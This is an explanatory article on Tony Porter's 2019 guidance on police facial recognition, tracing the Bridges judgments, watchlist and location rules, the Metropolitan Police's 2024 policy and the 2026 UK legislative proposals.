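# Tony Porter's 2019 guidance on police use of facial recognition

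## What the guidance was and what legal force it had

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces in real time. In October 2018 Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, sent police forces guidance on it, titled "The Police Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology with Surveillance Camera Systems". He published the same text on 15 March 2019, so it is usually dated 2019. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police in London were testing the technology on real crowds during this period, and Parliament had passed no Act specifically about it.

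Porter's document called the same technology automated facial recognition, or AFR. The guidance stood until December 2020, when he replaced it with the much longer *Facing the Camera*. By then the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Edward Bridges, a Cardiff campaigner.

### How the technology works

In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal divided the process into six stages. The police first assemble a watchlist of face images of the people they are looking for in that deployment, and the software turns the features of each face into numbers. A camera then films whoever comes into view. The software detects and isolates each face in the footage, extracts a numerical description called a biometric template, and compares it with those on the watchlist. Last, it gives each pair of faces a similarity score.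 The higher the score, the more likely it is that both pictures show the same person. If the score passes a set threshold, the software raises an alert. In South Wales an officer then looked at the two pictures and decided whether colleagues nearby should approach the person.

The manufacturer generally suggests the threshold, but most systems let the user change it freely. A lower threshold produces more false alerts, which flag someone who is not the person on the watchlist, while a higher one makes the software miss more of the people the police want. The High Court's earlier judgment in the same case, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019), gave 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% as common targets for the false alarm rate. If that rate is per face scanned, 0.1% would mean about 45 false alerts among 44,500 faces, the number South Wales Police scanned over one weekend event in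 Swansea, and 0.001% would mean fewer than one.

### The two trials

South Wales Police led the national testing, with Home Office grants and a licence for NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. Haddon-Cave and Swift counted about 50 deployments between May 2017 and April 2019, at events including rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. The force did not routinely record how many faces it scanned, but the judges estimated the total at around 500,000, though some people will have been scanned more than once. The force aimed to scan as many people as possible at each deployment, and the overwhelming majority were not suspected of any wrongdoing.

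The Metropolitan Police ran its own trial, and in September 2019 Porter directed readers of his newsletter to an independent report on it (Porter, 2019).

Porter's guidance came late for South Wales Police. When he sent it to forces, South Wales was about seventeen months into the two years of facial recognition use that the High Court counted. Both deployments that Bridges challenged, in Cardiff on 21 December 2017 and 27 March 2018, came before even the October version. By that autumn the force had been compiling watchlists and putting up signs for well over a year, so any use it made of the guidance would have meant changing existing practices.

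### Porter's office

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 created the post of Surveillance Camera Commissioner and required the Home Secretary to write a code of practice for surveillance cameras. The Surveillance Camera Code followed in June 2013. It consists mainly of twelve guiding principles for cameras of every kind, with a few lines on facial recognition. Any use of facial recognition must be clearly justified, proportionate and "suitably validated", and a person must intervene before anyone takes a decision that harms an individual. A footnote names the Commissioner as a source of advice on validation.

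Section 34 of the Act gives the Commissioner three functions: to encourage compliance with the Code, to review how it operates, and to advise on it, including on changes and breaches. Porter wrote in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2020) that he had "no powers of sanction or of enforcement, nor do I seek any". The Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection law, does have such powers, and their responsibilities overlapped wherever a camera recorded an identifiable person. Porter had an annual budget of £300,000, and at times in the year of the guidance he was short of a quarter to a half of his staff.

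A regulator in that position can persuade and publish advice. According to the government's guide for local authorities, *Surveillance camera code of practice*, updated in August 2026, a Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner now has the same three functions Porter had, under a Code whose current version dates from 2021.

### The document

The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Facing the camera* (2019), a government web page that takes its present title from the later text, has hosted both the 2019 guidance and its replacement. The page's history lists a first publication on 15 March 2019 and an update on 3 December 2020. Only the replacement is there now. The earlier wording is therefore known mainly from Porter's own descriptions and from the Court of Appeal, which summarised the document in an annex and cited some of it by paragraph. There are few direct quotations.

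Porter said the guidance was meant to help forces meet their obligations under the 2012 Act and the Code. According to the Court of Appeal, he explained which matters fell to him and which to the Information Commissioner, then concentrated on whether a deployment was necessary and proportionate. He also advised on risk assessment and on using his office's self-assessment tool. Paragraphs 14.1 to 14.3 dealt with the images on watchlists. In paragraph 1.8 he described the guidance as showing how he was "minded to construe" the Act and the Code "in the absence of case law". He was therefore offering only his own reading of rules that no court had yet applied to this technology, and the first judgment came eleven months later.

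Porter seems to have cited the wrong section of the Act by mistake. In both the guidance and his April 2019 newsletter, he traced the forces' obligations to section 31(1), but section 31 concerns the Home Secretary's duty to keep the Code under review. The duty on the police is in section 33, which is cited on the page for the replacement guidance. Neither judgment depended on which section Porter cited.

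In the newsletter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2019) presented the guidance as a set of legal, ethical and operational considerations that forces "may wish to consider" before and during a deployment. The newsletter also reprinted a summary of his evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He had drafted the guidance with in mind the strict rules on covert surveillance in the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. He told the committee that overt facial recognition was arguably more invasive than some covert techniques, yet had no comparably clear framework, and that it was for government and Parliament to decide whether it needed similar controls.

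Porter had thus adopted some of the caution of the covert surveillance regime, but he could not give his guidance the same legal force. His annual report condenses his advice to forces into seven steps. Four of them amount to consulting a solicitor, the officer who authorises covert surveillance, the force's data protection officer and Porter's own office. The others are to justify the use and assess its risks, to engage the community, and to keep a thorough audit trail.

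### The *Bridges* case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner supported by the campaign group Liberty, sued the Chief Constable of South Wales Police in October 2018, the month Porter sent out the guidance. He said that cameras had caught his face on a shopping street and outside a defence exhibition, and he challenged those two deployments and the force's continuing use of the technology. The Home Secretary took part as an interested party, and the Information Commissioner and Porter were interveners, who could put arguments to the court without being on either side. The High Court dismissed the whole claim on 4 September 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed Bridges's appeal on three of its five grounds. The judges held that the force had interfered with his privacy, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects, in a way that was not "in accordance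 with the law" (ground 1), and that its data protection impact assessment was deficient as a result (ground 3). They also held that the force had not met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their actions may discriminate (ground 5). They rejected his arguments that the two deployments were disproportionate (ground 2) and that the High Court should have decided whether the force's policy document on sensitive data was adequate (ground 4). The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully in the ways identified under grounds 1, 3 and 5.

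Porter's position in court differed somewhat from what he said elsewhere. He argued to the High Court that the Code was a key element of the law that made deployments lawful, and the court agreed with him that it offered a "full system approach" to regulating surveillance cameras. His April 2019 newsletter, from the month in which he applied to intervene, quotes him telling Politico that public trust required a very clear regulatory framework and that he did not think one existed. These positions are compatible, since laws can be sufficient for a judge and still be hard for a police officer to use. But Bridges's lawyers quoted Porter's doubts about the legislation to support their own case.

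### Statute, Code and guidance

Acts of Parliament ranked highest among the rules that bound the two forces, chiefly the Human Rights Act 1998, the Data Protection Act 2018, the Equality Act and the 2012 Act itself. The Surveillance Camera Code comes next, and the Home Secretary can issue it only after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft. Under section 33, a chief officer of police "must have regard" to the Code, which means considering it but not necessarily following it in every case. Departing from the Code does not by itself make an officer liable to prosecution or a civil claim, but a court may count a failure to have regard to it against the force when deciding another question.

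Porter's guidance ranks below both. Parliament never voted on it, and the Court of Appeal noted that South Wales Police had no duty to have regard to it. A chief constable could decide not to follow it without that decision alone breaching a legal duty. Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, described its successor, *Facing the Camera*, as "guidance and not law" and added that he had no regulatory powers beyond it.

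In his annual report, however, Porter listed the 2019 guidance beside the common law, data protection law and the Code as part of the framework that the High Court had relied on and found adequate. The judgment does not support this. In addition to the common law, Haddon-Cave and Swift named three layers of law: Acts of Parliament, codes of practice issued under those Acts, and the force's own policies. In their conclusion they identified these as the Data Protection Act, the Surveillance Camera Code and the South Wales policy documents. Porter's guidance appears in the annex of legal materials and in a footnote to the passage on the Code. In the footnote the judges acknowledged that it gave additional information about how the twelve principles apply to facial recognition, but wrote that it "does not itself give rise to any legally enforceable standard". They had included the three layers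 because each did provide such standards, so the footnote in effect excludes the guidance from the framework.

The omission was due to the guidance's status, not its timing. The most important of the force's policies, its Standard Operating Procedure, appeared in November 2018, also after both Cardiff deployments, and the judges counted it. Porter's milder remark on the same page of his report, that the court had recognised his guidance as relevant, is better supported. The Court of Appeal discussed the guidance in two paragraphs, where the judges looked for rules on watchlists and locations and did not find the ones they needed.

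The appeal judges accepted that a force's local policies can count as law for the purposes of Article 8, provided the force publishes them. If a force had written Porter's advice into its published procedures, a court could have held the force to that advice.

There is little evidence that South Wales Police used the guidance. The force had consulted Porter about its use of CCTV cameras, and it published its operating procedure a month after he circulated the guidance. Both courts described that procedure, but neither linked it to the guidance. When the appeal judges asked what governed whom the force looked for and where, its barrister took them through its impact assessments and operating procedure. The judges did not mention the guidance in their account of his answer. The Metropolitan Police was not a party to the case, and the judgments do not show whether it used the guidance.

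## When deployment is legitimate, proportionate and open

### The seven steps

Porter listed his seven steps in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's annual report with almost no explanation. The evidence in *Bridges* helps to show what each is for, since South Wales Police had to deal with most of the same questions.

Porter told forces to consult a solicitor "before proceeding". No Act gave the police a specific power to use live facial recognition, so a force had to work out which power it was relying on and what limited it. South Wales Police relied on the common law, which allows officers to gather information to prevent and detect crime. Bridges argued that the common law was not enough, but Haddon-Cave and Swift held that it was, and both sides accepted this by the time of the appeal.

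The officer who authorises covert surveillance could confirm that a deployment did not need authorisation. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, surveillance is covert if the police carry it out in a manner "calculated to ensure" that the people they are watching do not know about it. A force that kept quiet about its cameras to catch someone might therefore need authorisation for equipment it considered overt.

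Forces also had to justify the use and assess its risks, which guards against using the technology merely because it exists. Under the Surveillance Camera Code, a force should choose a system to suit its purpose, not because funding or a new invention is available. South Wales faced that risk because Home Office grants funded its trial.

Engaging the community and being open protect people's ability to object, since people who don't know a camera scanned them cannot complain or sue. The audit trail helps prevent a force from thinking up reasons afterwards. South Wales Police wrote a report on each deployment, recording the purpose and reasons in advance and adding the results later.

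Porter wanted forces to consult both his office and their data protection officer because he distinguished surveillance from the handling of the data it produces. His office advised on surveillance under the 2012 Act. The data protection officer might have caught a mistake that South Wales Police made in court. The force argued that it was processing the personal data only of people on the watchlist, because it could not name anyone else. Haddon-Cave and Swift rejected this because the software has to distinguish each passing face from every other to compare it with the watchlist.

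Most of the list is procedural. Only the instruction to justify the use concerns whether a force should deploy the cameras at all, and the list includes no standard for judging whether a reason is good enough.

### The comparison with covert surveillance

Porter's main argument for caution in the 2019 guidance was that the "potential for intrusion" from facial recognition was "arguably consistent with" that from some covert tactics. He went further in his evidence to MPs, and wrote in his annual report that linked camera systems and databases could become more intrusive than authorised covert surveillance.

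The law on covert surveillance applies when the police hide what they are doing, regardless of how much they learn or about how many people. An officer therefore needs authorisation to follow one suspect secretly through a town centre, but a force doesn't need it to openly turn thousands of faces into biometric templates. Porter thought this gap would damage public confidence as overt cameras grew more capable. The distinction still has some merit, because people who know about surveillance can avoid or challenge it.

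Haddon-Cave and Swift quoted these passages of Porter's guidance to support their finding that scanning a face interferes with private life, even if the police delete the data at once. But they rejected his comparison when they considered whether the law was adequate. They held that South Wales Police had publicised its cameras enough for the surveillance to count as overt, so earlier rulings on the need for a judge or an independent body to approve covert surveillance in advance did not apply. They wrote that it would be "wrong in principle" to start by treating the technology as equivalent to covert interception.

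The Court of Appeal judges agreed that the force needed no covert surveillance authorisation, but they did not accept that facial recognition was like taking photographs or using ordinary CCTV. The force's barrister had proposed that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be, and the judges were prepared to adopt this principle. They placed facial recognition between two earlier cases. In *S v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights had condemned the blanket retention of fingerprints and DNA from people never convicted of an offence. In *Catt*, the UK Supreme Court had accepted general data protection law and police codes as a sufficient basis for keeping records of a peace campaigner's attendance at public protests.

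The judges gave four reasons for this middle position: the technology was new, it processed images of many people who were of no interest to the police, data protection law classed the data as sensitive, and the processing was automated. Novelty is the weakest reason because it will fade as the technology becomes familiar, while the others will hold for as long as the software works this way. Porter thus got roughly half of what his comparison implied, because the police needed more specific published rules but not outside approval for each deployment.

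### The Cardiff deployments

On 21 December 2017 South Wales Police parked one marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, and ran its cameras from 8 am to 4 pm. According to Haddon-Cave and Swift, the force was looking mainly for wanted "Priority and Prolific Offenders" and had 919 people on its watchlists. The software raised ten alerts. Eight were correct, and officers made two arrests. The other two were false. Officers did not intervene on one of these, which suggests that they approached the wrong person on the other.

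On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to the Motorpoint Arena during a defence exhibition, from 8.30 am to 4 pm. People involved in past protests there had caused criminal damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists held just over 500 people. The software produced one alert, which correctly identified a woman who had received a suspended prison sentence for a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told the event commander that she was there and took no further action.

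The force usually announced deployments on Facebook and Twitter, put A2-sized notices on its vans and about 100 metres from the cameras, and handed out cards nearby. Bridges said that he came within about three metres of the van in Queen Street without seeing a sign, and that at the arena he didn't know about the cameras until he saw the van. The High Court thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned were unaware of it. Their unawareness did not make the surveillance covert, because the legal test is whether the police set out to conceal it.

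Inspector Lloyd of South Wales Police, however, told the court that the force might sometimes withhold the details of a deployment so that a wanted person was more likely to come and be arrested. The judges quoted this evidence, but their explanation of why the surveillance was overt relied partly on the social media announcements. They did not say whether a deployment without such announcements would also be overt.

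If a face matched nobody on the watchlist, the system deleted the image and the biometric template at once, and no officer saw them. It kept images for up to 24 hours if they had triggered an alert, and kept match reports and the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days. The Court of Appeal called the immediate deletion crucial and hoped that future rules would require it, instead of leaving it as a description in a policy document. Deletion also meant that by the time Bridges sued, nobody could check whether the cameras had scanned him. The force accepted that they had, so that the courts could decide the case.

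### Why the courts found them proportionate

The courts applied a four-part test from an earlier case, *Bank Mellat*. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, and the measure must be rationally connected to that aim. Bridges disputed neither point. But he argued before the High Court that the police could have used more ordinary CCTV at the arena, which would have been less intrusive. Haddon-Cave and Swift answered that CCTV could not have shown officers whether anyone there was on the watchlist.

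Finally, the judges considered whether the police had struck a fair balance between the individual and the community. They said they were applying close scrutiny because the data was sensitive. They noted that the force had used the cameras openly, for a limited time, over a small area and to find particular people. Officers had arrested nobody by mistake, and only Bridges had complained. The software would have processed and discarded his data almost instantly, and no officer had tried to identify him or spoken to him.

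On appeal, Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, argued that the High Court had weighed the benefit to the whole community against the effect on Bridges alone, when it should have counted the intrusion on everyone who passed the cameras. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, although it did not need to decide the point because it had already found the interference unlawful on other grounds. The judges noted that Bridges had based his claim on the use of the technology against him. They added that the effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on him, and that such an effect does not carry more weight because more people share it. Weighing the benefit against the intrusion required judgement, they wrote, and was "not a question of simple multiplication".

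This is easier to accept for one day in Queen Street than as a general rule. If a brief scan counts for almost nothing however many people undergo it, it is hard to say when a force has scanned too many. The judges themselves had treated the size of the crowd as a reason for more precise law. They also left open the possibility that a court might weigh the effect on everyone if someone challenged a general policy instead of particular deployments.

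The High Court heard that, in trials, the technology had led to arrests or other outcomes in 37 cases where existing methods had not found the person. It scanned about 500,000 faces, so there was roughly one such case for every 13,500 faces. Whether these results justify the scanning depends on how much weight each of the other scans deserves, which the two sides disputed.

### The Trafford Centre

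Porter had considered everyone a system would scan when he dealt with a private scheme in 2018. His blog post as Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Working together on automatic facial recognition* (2018), describes the case without naming the place or the police force. A company had been using facial recognition and felt confident about it because it had completed a data protection impact assessment. The police wanted to use the system to find missing and wanted people, and the Surveillance Camera Code applied to them, though not to private companies. Porter objected that this group was tiny compared with the number of people the system would scan.

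At Porter's request, the police met lawyers, senior officers and the centre's security staff. The police then accepted that the scheme was not proportionate and withdrew. The company also stopped. Porter wrote that it had not realised working with the police would bring duties under freedom of information law and the rules on criminal investigations.

Forbes Solicitors' *Trafford Centre Mass Surveillance* (2018) identified the place as the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre in Manchester. The firm estimated that 15 million people were scanned between April and September 2018, a figure that presumably counts repeat visits. That is around 80,000 a day, compared with an average of about 10,000 faces for each South Wales deployment. BFEG, a group that advises the Home Office on the ethics of biometrics and forensics, named Greater Manchester Police as the partner force. Porter praised the police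 for coming to him before going ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the solicitors' account that the system had been comparing shoppers with a police watchlist for months.

Porter's reasoning here is close to the multiplication that the appeal judges later refused to do. The cases also differ in scale, since a van in a street for eight hours is a much smaller deployment than cameras that scan every shopper for half a year. No court ruled on the Trafford Centre, so nobody knows whether a court would have accepted Porter's reasoning. The case does show that his approach could stop a scheme he had no power to forbid, at least where the police were willing to listen.

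### Guidance, a stronger Code or a new law

Campaigners doubted that such advice was enough. In July 2018, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *An ethical approach to automated facial recognition* (2018) noted that the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch were already challenging the police trials in court. Bridges, with Liberty's support, wanted the law to specify when and where the police could use the cameras, whom they could look for and what they could do with the data. The Information Commissioner asked the High Court for something similar, including independent authorisation of each use. Haddon-Cave and Swift thought such detailed legislation was neither necessary nor practical.

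In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a moratorium on facial recognition until there was a legal framework for it. On 31 October, about eight weeks after the High Court's ruling, the Information Commissioner called for a binding statutory code.

In his annual report, Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, argued for strengthening the existing Code's rules on authorising facial recognition rather than writing a new code for every kind of biometric or surveillance technology. He also wanted the Code to cover more organisations, calling it "absolute nonsense" that the smallest parish councils had to have regard to it while the operators of far larger camera systems did not. The Home Office had promised in June 2018 to revise the Code, and he described progress as "glacial".

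The Court of Appeal later gave this position some support. The judges said the Code could in principle set requirements for watchlists and for local policies on where to use the cameras, so the government could have addressed the main defects without a new Act. Even with a better Code, forces would only have had a duty to have regard to it, and Porter would have had no power to enforce it. Professional Security reported that after the appeal, near the end of his term, Porter called for a review of overt surveillance as a whole.

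### The proposals of 2026

The government eventually chose new legislation. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In its *Options assessment*, the Home Office called the existing law a "patchwork" and worried that its complexity limited public confidence and might leave the police too unsure of their position to use the technology on a larger scale. The proposed law was therefore partly a way to expand the technology's use.

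Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complained that facial recognition had already spread through police forces without specific legislation. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026) made the proposal nearest to Porter's comparison with covert surveillance. It took the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs the interception of communications, as its model and recommended that certain uses be a criminal offence unless the police met the legal conditions. William Webster, who had worked on public engagement under Porter and now holds the successor post, asked in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) for a regulatory regime that would put principles such as necessity into practice.

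The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after it closed. Officials had promised an answer within 12 weeks. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it would legislate for the police and other public bodies, and create a single independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) added that in extreme cases this body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Use would have to be "intelligence led and proportionate", which the department said meant limiting it to areas where officers believe wanted people could be present. The police would have a statutory code, and so would private businesses, whose partnerships with the police had worried Porter since the Trafford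 Centre.

The proposals followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of facial recognition vans. The announcement also reported that a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police recorded a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the year before, but without a comparison area it is impossible to tell from that figure what the cameras contributed. The High Court found the Cardiff deployments proportionate partly because they lasted a limited time and covered a small area. Fixed cameras weaken both reasons, though how much would depend on how often the police switch them on.

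Webster welcomed the plans on 17 November, in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said the government still had much to settle. He asked how the new law would measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would go into the Act and which only into the code, and whether the oversight body would have enough money and expertise. He had watched recent deployments and seen that practice varied between forces. When he wrote, ministers had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

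## Who may be put on a watchlist, and where cameras may be used

### Porter's advice and the Code

How intrusive a deployment is depends largely on whom the police are looking for and where they put the cameras. Paragraphs 14.1 to 14.3 of Porter's 2019 guidance cover watchlist images. The Court of Appeal cited these paragraphs without quoting them, and Haddon-Cave and Swift summarised his advice on watchlists as "suggestions concerning the nature of images used to produce watchlists".

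The Surveillance Camera Code went further, saying that a force should have a clear policy for deciding when to add a "known individual's details" to a database used for matching. Forces should also check regularly that the underlying data was fit for purpose, and keep it no longer than they needed it. But the Code did not say what the policy on inclusion should contain, so a force could have satisfied that paragraph with a clear policy of adding anyone of interest to its officers.

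### The lists in South Wales and London

South Wales Police took most of its watchlist images from its database of custody photographs. On each of the two days that Bridges challenged, it used three lists, labelled by colour.

| List | Queen Street, 21 December 2017 | Motorpoint Arena, 27 March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 person suspected of a serious crime | 6 people arrested at the previous year's event |
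| Amber | 382 people wanted on warrants | 347 people wanted on warrants |
| Purple | 536 suspects | 161 suspects |
| Total | 919 | 514 |

The judges described the December purple list as containing, in effect, everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The March list was much shorter, but the suspected offences still ranged from the most minor to the most serious. According to the judgments, the force's watchlists usually held 400 to 800 people, which does not match the Queen Street total. The only fixed limit was 2,000 images, which was due to a contract restriction, according to the force's operating procedure.

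According to Haddon-Cave and Swift, the force drew on seven categories of people:

- people wanted on warrants
- people unlawfully at large after escaping from custody
- people suspected of crimes
- people who might need protection, such as missing persons
- people whose presence at a particular event caused concern
- people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes
- vulnerable people

The force could put suspects and people wanted on warrants on a watchlist however minor the offence. It did not need a reason to expect them at the location, although in practice it listed only people with a South Wales offence or warrant. Someone wanted for a minor offence in Swansea could therefore be on the list in Cardiff.

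The intelligence category was the vaguest. The force told the High Court that in practice "intelligence" meant knowing that a particular person would attend a particular event, and that it used this knowledge to prevent and detect crime. That is narrower than "possible interest", but it described officers' usual practice and did not limit them to it.

The force generally chose locations where it could scan the most faces, and sometimes events that had attracted disorder or crime. It could therefore choose a place because it was crowded, even if it had no information that anyone on the watchlist would be there.

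The Metropolitan Police's trial watchlists are harder to reconstruct. The force has used facial recognition since 2016, but in a later case about its rules, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) noted that nobody had directed them to any part of the policy that applied before September 2024. Their account of the trial period doesn't give the categories of people listed or the size of the lists.

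### The High Court's view

Haddon-Cave and Swift held that compiling the South Wales watchlists was well within the police's common law powers. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed the force to take and use custody photographs. Earlier cases had required specific legislation for "intrusive methods", but the judges took the phrase to mean physical intrusion, such as entering a home or taking a DNA swab.

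The judges also found no reasonable basis for complaint about including people of possible interest on watchlists. Bridges was not on any list, so he could not claim to be a victim of how the force compiled them.

A power can exist without adequate rules for its use. Haddon-Cave and Swift saw no need for detailed legislation and thought the principles of data protection law were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions about whom to list. In their view, the fact that the force might improve its policies during the trial did not show that the existing ones were deficient.

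### The Court of Appeal's two questions

The Court of Appeal concentrated on the rules for using the technology, since the police's power to use it was no longer in dispute. An interference with privacy is "in accordance with the law" only if people can find the relevant rules and foresee how they might apply. The rules must also limit officials' discretion, so that the extent of a power does not depend on the will of the person using it. The judges treated this as a yes-or-no question, and it made no difference that the technology was still being trialled.

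In substance, existing data protection law and the force's policies required only that the use of the technology be necessary for a proper law enforcement purpose. The judges held that this left individual officers too much discretion on two points, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". It was not clear whom the police could put on a watchlist, or whether there were any criteria for choosing where to use the cameras.

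The judges first checked the national documents for rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where cameras could be used. The Code covered neither. The 2019 guidance dealt with the images on a watchlist, but it set no requirements for what a force's policy should say about who could be listed and gave no advice on what the policy should say about locations. The judges called these gaps "the two critical defects" in the legal framework.

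South Wales Police's documents did not fill the gaps either. Its privacy impact assessment listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three as objective, but thought the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later data protection impact assessment left out the intelligence category, so the two documents were inconsistent about whom the force was looking for.

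Under the force's Standard Operating Procedure, officers had to consider the size of the watchlist, the quality and origin of the images, and the "rationale for inclusion". They had to record a reason for listing people, but the procedure did not specify which reasons were acceptable. Its most definite rule on who could be listed was that children under 18 ordinarily would not be, because the software was less accurate on young faces.

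Better images can reduce the software's mistakes, but the intelligence category shows why advice about images could not settle who belonged on a watchlist. If officers were curious about a woman they had once arrested but never charged, they might have a recent custody photograph of her that was sharp enough to pass any quality test. The force would still have no rule for deciding whether to list her, beyond Porter's general advice on necessity and proportionality. A wanted murderer, by contrast, plainly belongs on the list, but a blurred photograph of him may be unusable.

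On where cameras may be used, the force's barrister cited a statement that the force had used them at events ranging from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. The judges replied that this described past practice but did not set a rule. One rule they gave as an example would require officers to have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist will be there. They suggested that a good answer to the "who question" might largely settle the "where question", since the police would often choose a location because they expected to find someone on the list there.

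The judges did not draft a policy for the force, and said they did not want to be too prescriptive about its content. Porter could have helped by advising forces to publish their watchlist categories and their criteria for choosing locations. But he wrote the guidance before any court had considered the question, and the first judges to consider it thought such detail unnecessary.

### Why the impact assessment failed too

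The same gaps made the force's data protection impact assessment defective. Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires these assessments to cover the risks to people's rights and the measures planned to address those risks. The Court of Appeal rejected several criticisms of the document. The force had recognised that privacy rights were relevant and had made clear that it would scan large numbers of people.

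The force had assumed that its use of the technology would comply with Article 8 if officers followed the plan. That was wrong, because the plan left too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use cameras. The judges said the "inevitable consequence" was that the force had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to deal with them. A force could therefore follow Porter's advice to carry out a risk assessment and still break the law if the assessment started from inadequate rules.

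### The national rules that followed

Porter published *Facing the Camera* less than four months after the appeal judgment. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner called it "significantly more detailed" than the 2019 guidance and said it went beyond what the law strictly required. But like the earlier guidance, it did not bind the police.

Under the revised Surveillance Camera Code, in force from early 2022, chief officers should publish the categories of people they will include on watchlists and their criteria for deciding when and where to use the cameras. This makes the rules easier to find, but each force still chooses its own categories and criteria, so they can differ between forces.

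In *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* (2022), the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, announced guidance that aimed for consistency. Counter Terror Business' *New guidance on live facial recognition technology* reported that forces had to target each use, base it on intelligence and set a start and end time. Each image had to be necessary and proportionate, and officers had to review the images before every deployment. Fraser Sampson, Porter's successor, raised a few concerns about the guidance.

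The College's guidance includes tests of necessity and proportionality, but the Court of Appeal had found similar general requirements inadequate in South Wales. The guidance also sets out the categories of people the police may look for, which comes closer to meeting the court's objection.

### The Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy

The Metropolitan Police gave the most detailed answer to the two questions, partly under pressure from a new case. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the force's software matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was wanted on a warrant for breaching bail. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. In May he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the force, arguing that its policy did too little to limit who could be on a watchlist and where officers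 could use the cameras.

In June the force asked to pause the case while it reviewed the policy, and accepted that parts of it were unclearly worded. It had decided in March, before the claim, to carry out a review. The new policy took effect on 11 September 2024. The force settled the original claim and paid Thompson, but he and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, each with its own rules on people and places. The force may use the cameras to look for particular people where specific intelligence suggests they are likely to be. It may also use them to protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat to public safety. It used them at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November. Finally, it may use them in a "hotspot" for crime or missing people.

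A watchlist for a crime hotspot may include people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious crimes and certain offenders under court orders. It may also include people whom local police reasonably suspect of the main types of offence in that hotspot. The policy lists eleven broad types, from theft to modern slavery, so how far this narrows the watchlist depends heavily on which types the authorising officer selects. No category covers people who are merely of interest. The nearest covers victims of serious crime, whom the force may list if this is necessary for an investigation or their safety and specific intelligence suggests they will be near the cameras.

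The dispute over locations was mainly about crime hotspots. The policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. The force divides the map of London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. A hexagon can qualify on either measure, so between a quarter and a half of them could be hotspots under the policy's wording. Officers may also use cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. If that distance is measured from the hotspot's edge, the surrounding zone has about six times the area of the hexagon.

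Thompson and Carlo relied on a mathematical analysis by Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, to argue that the force could choose almost any busy part of the city. The policy also does not require officers to expect anyone on the watchlist to be at a crime hotspot, a requirement the Court of Appeal had given as an example of a possible rule. Holgate and Farbey pointed out that neither court in *Bridges* had treated such a requirement as essential.

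### The 2026 judgment and the West End cameras

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer, the court rejected the argument that officers had unlawfully broad discretion over when, where and against whom to use the technology.

Holgate and Farbey held that a broad discretion can be lawful, and that the question was whether the rules did enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They noted that every deployment had to meet all the policy's conditions, including those on people, places and proportionality, and that officers worked within a clear chain of command. How much discretion is too much is a question of proportionality, which Thompson and Carlo had not raised.

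This is a fairly generous reading of *Bridges*. The Court of Appeal had objected to "too much discretion", and Dan Squires, who represented the claimants in both cases, emphasised that passage. Holgate and Farbey put more weight on the lack of clear criteria in South Wales. On their approach, a force can meet the legal test with criteria that cover a large part of a city, provided those criteria govern officers' decisions.

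In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, a commentary on the case, Page (2026) argued that the narrow challenge had left significant questions unanswered, including one about permanent cameras. The judges declined to consider the possible consequences of permanent systems such as the one in Croydon because that would involve speculation.

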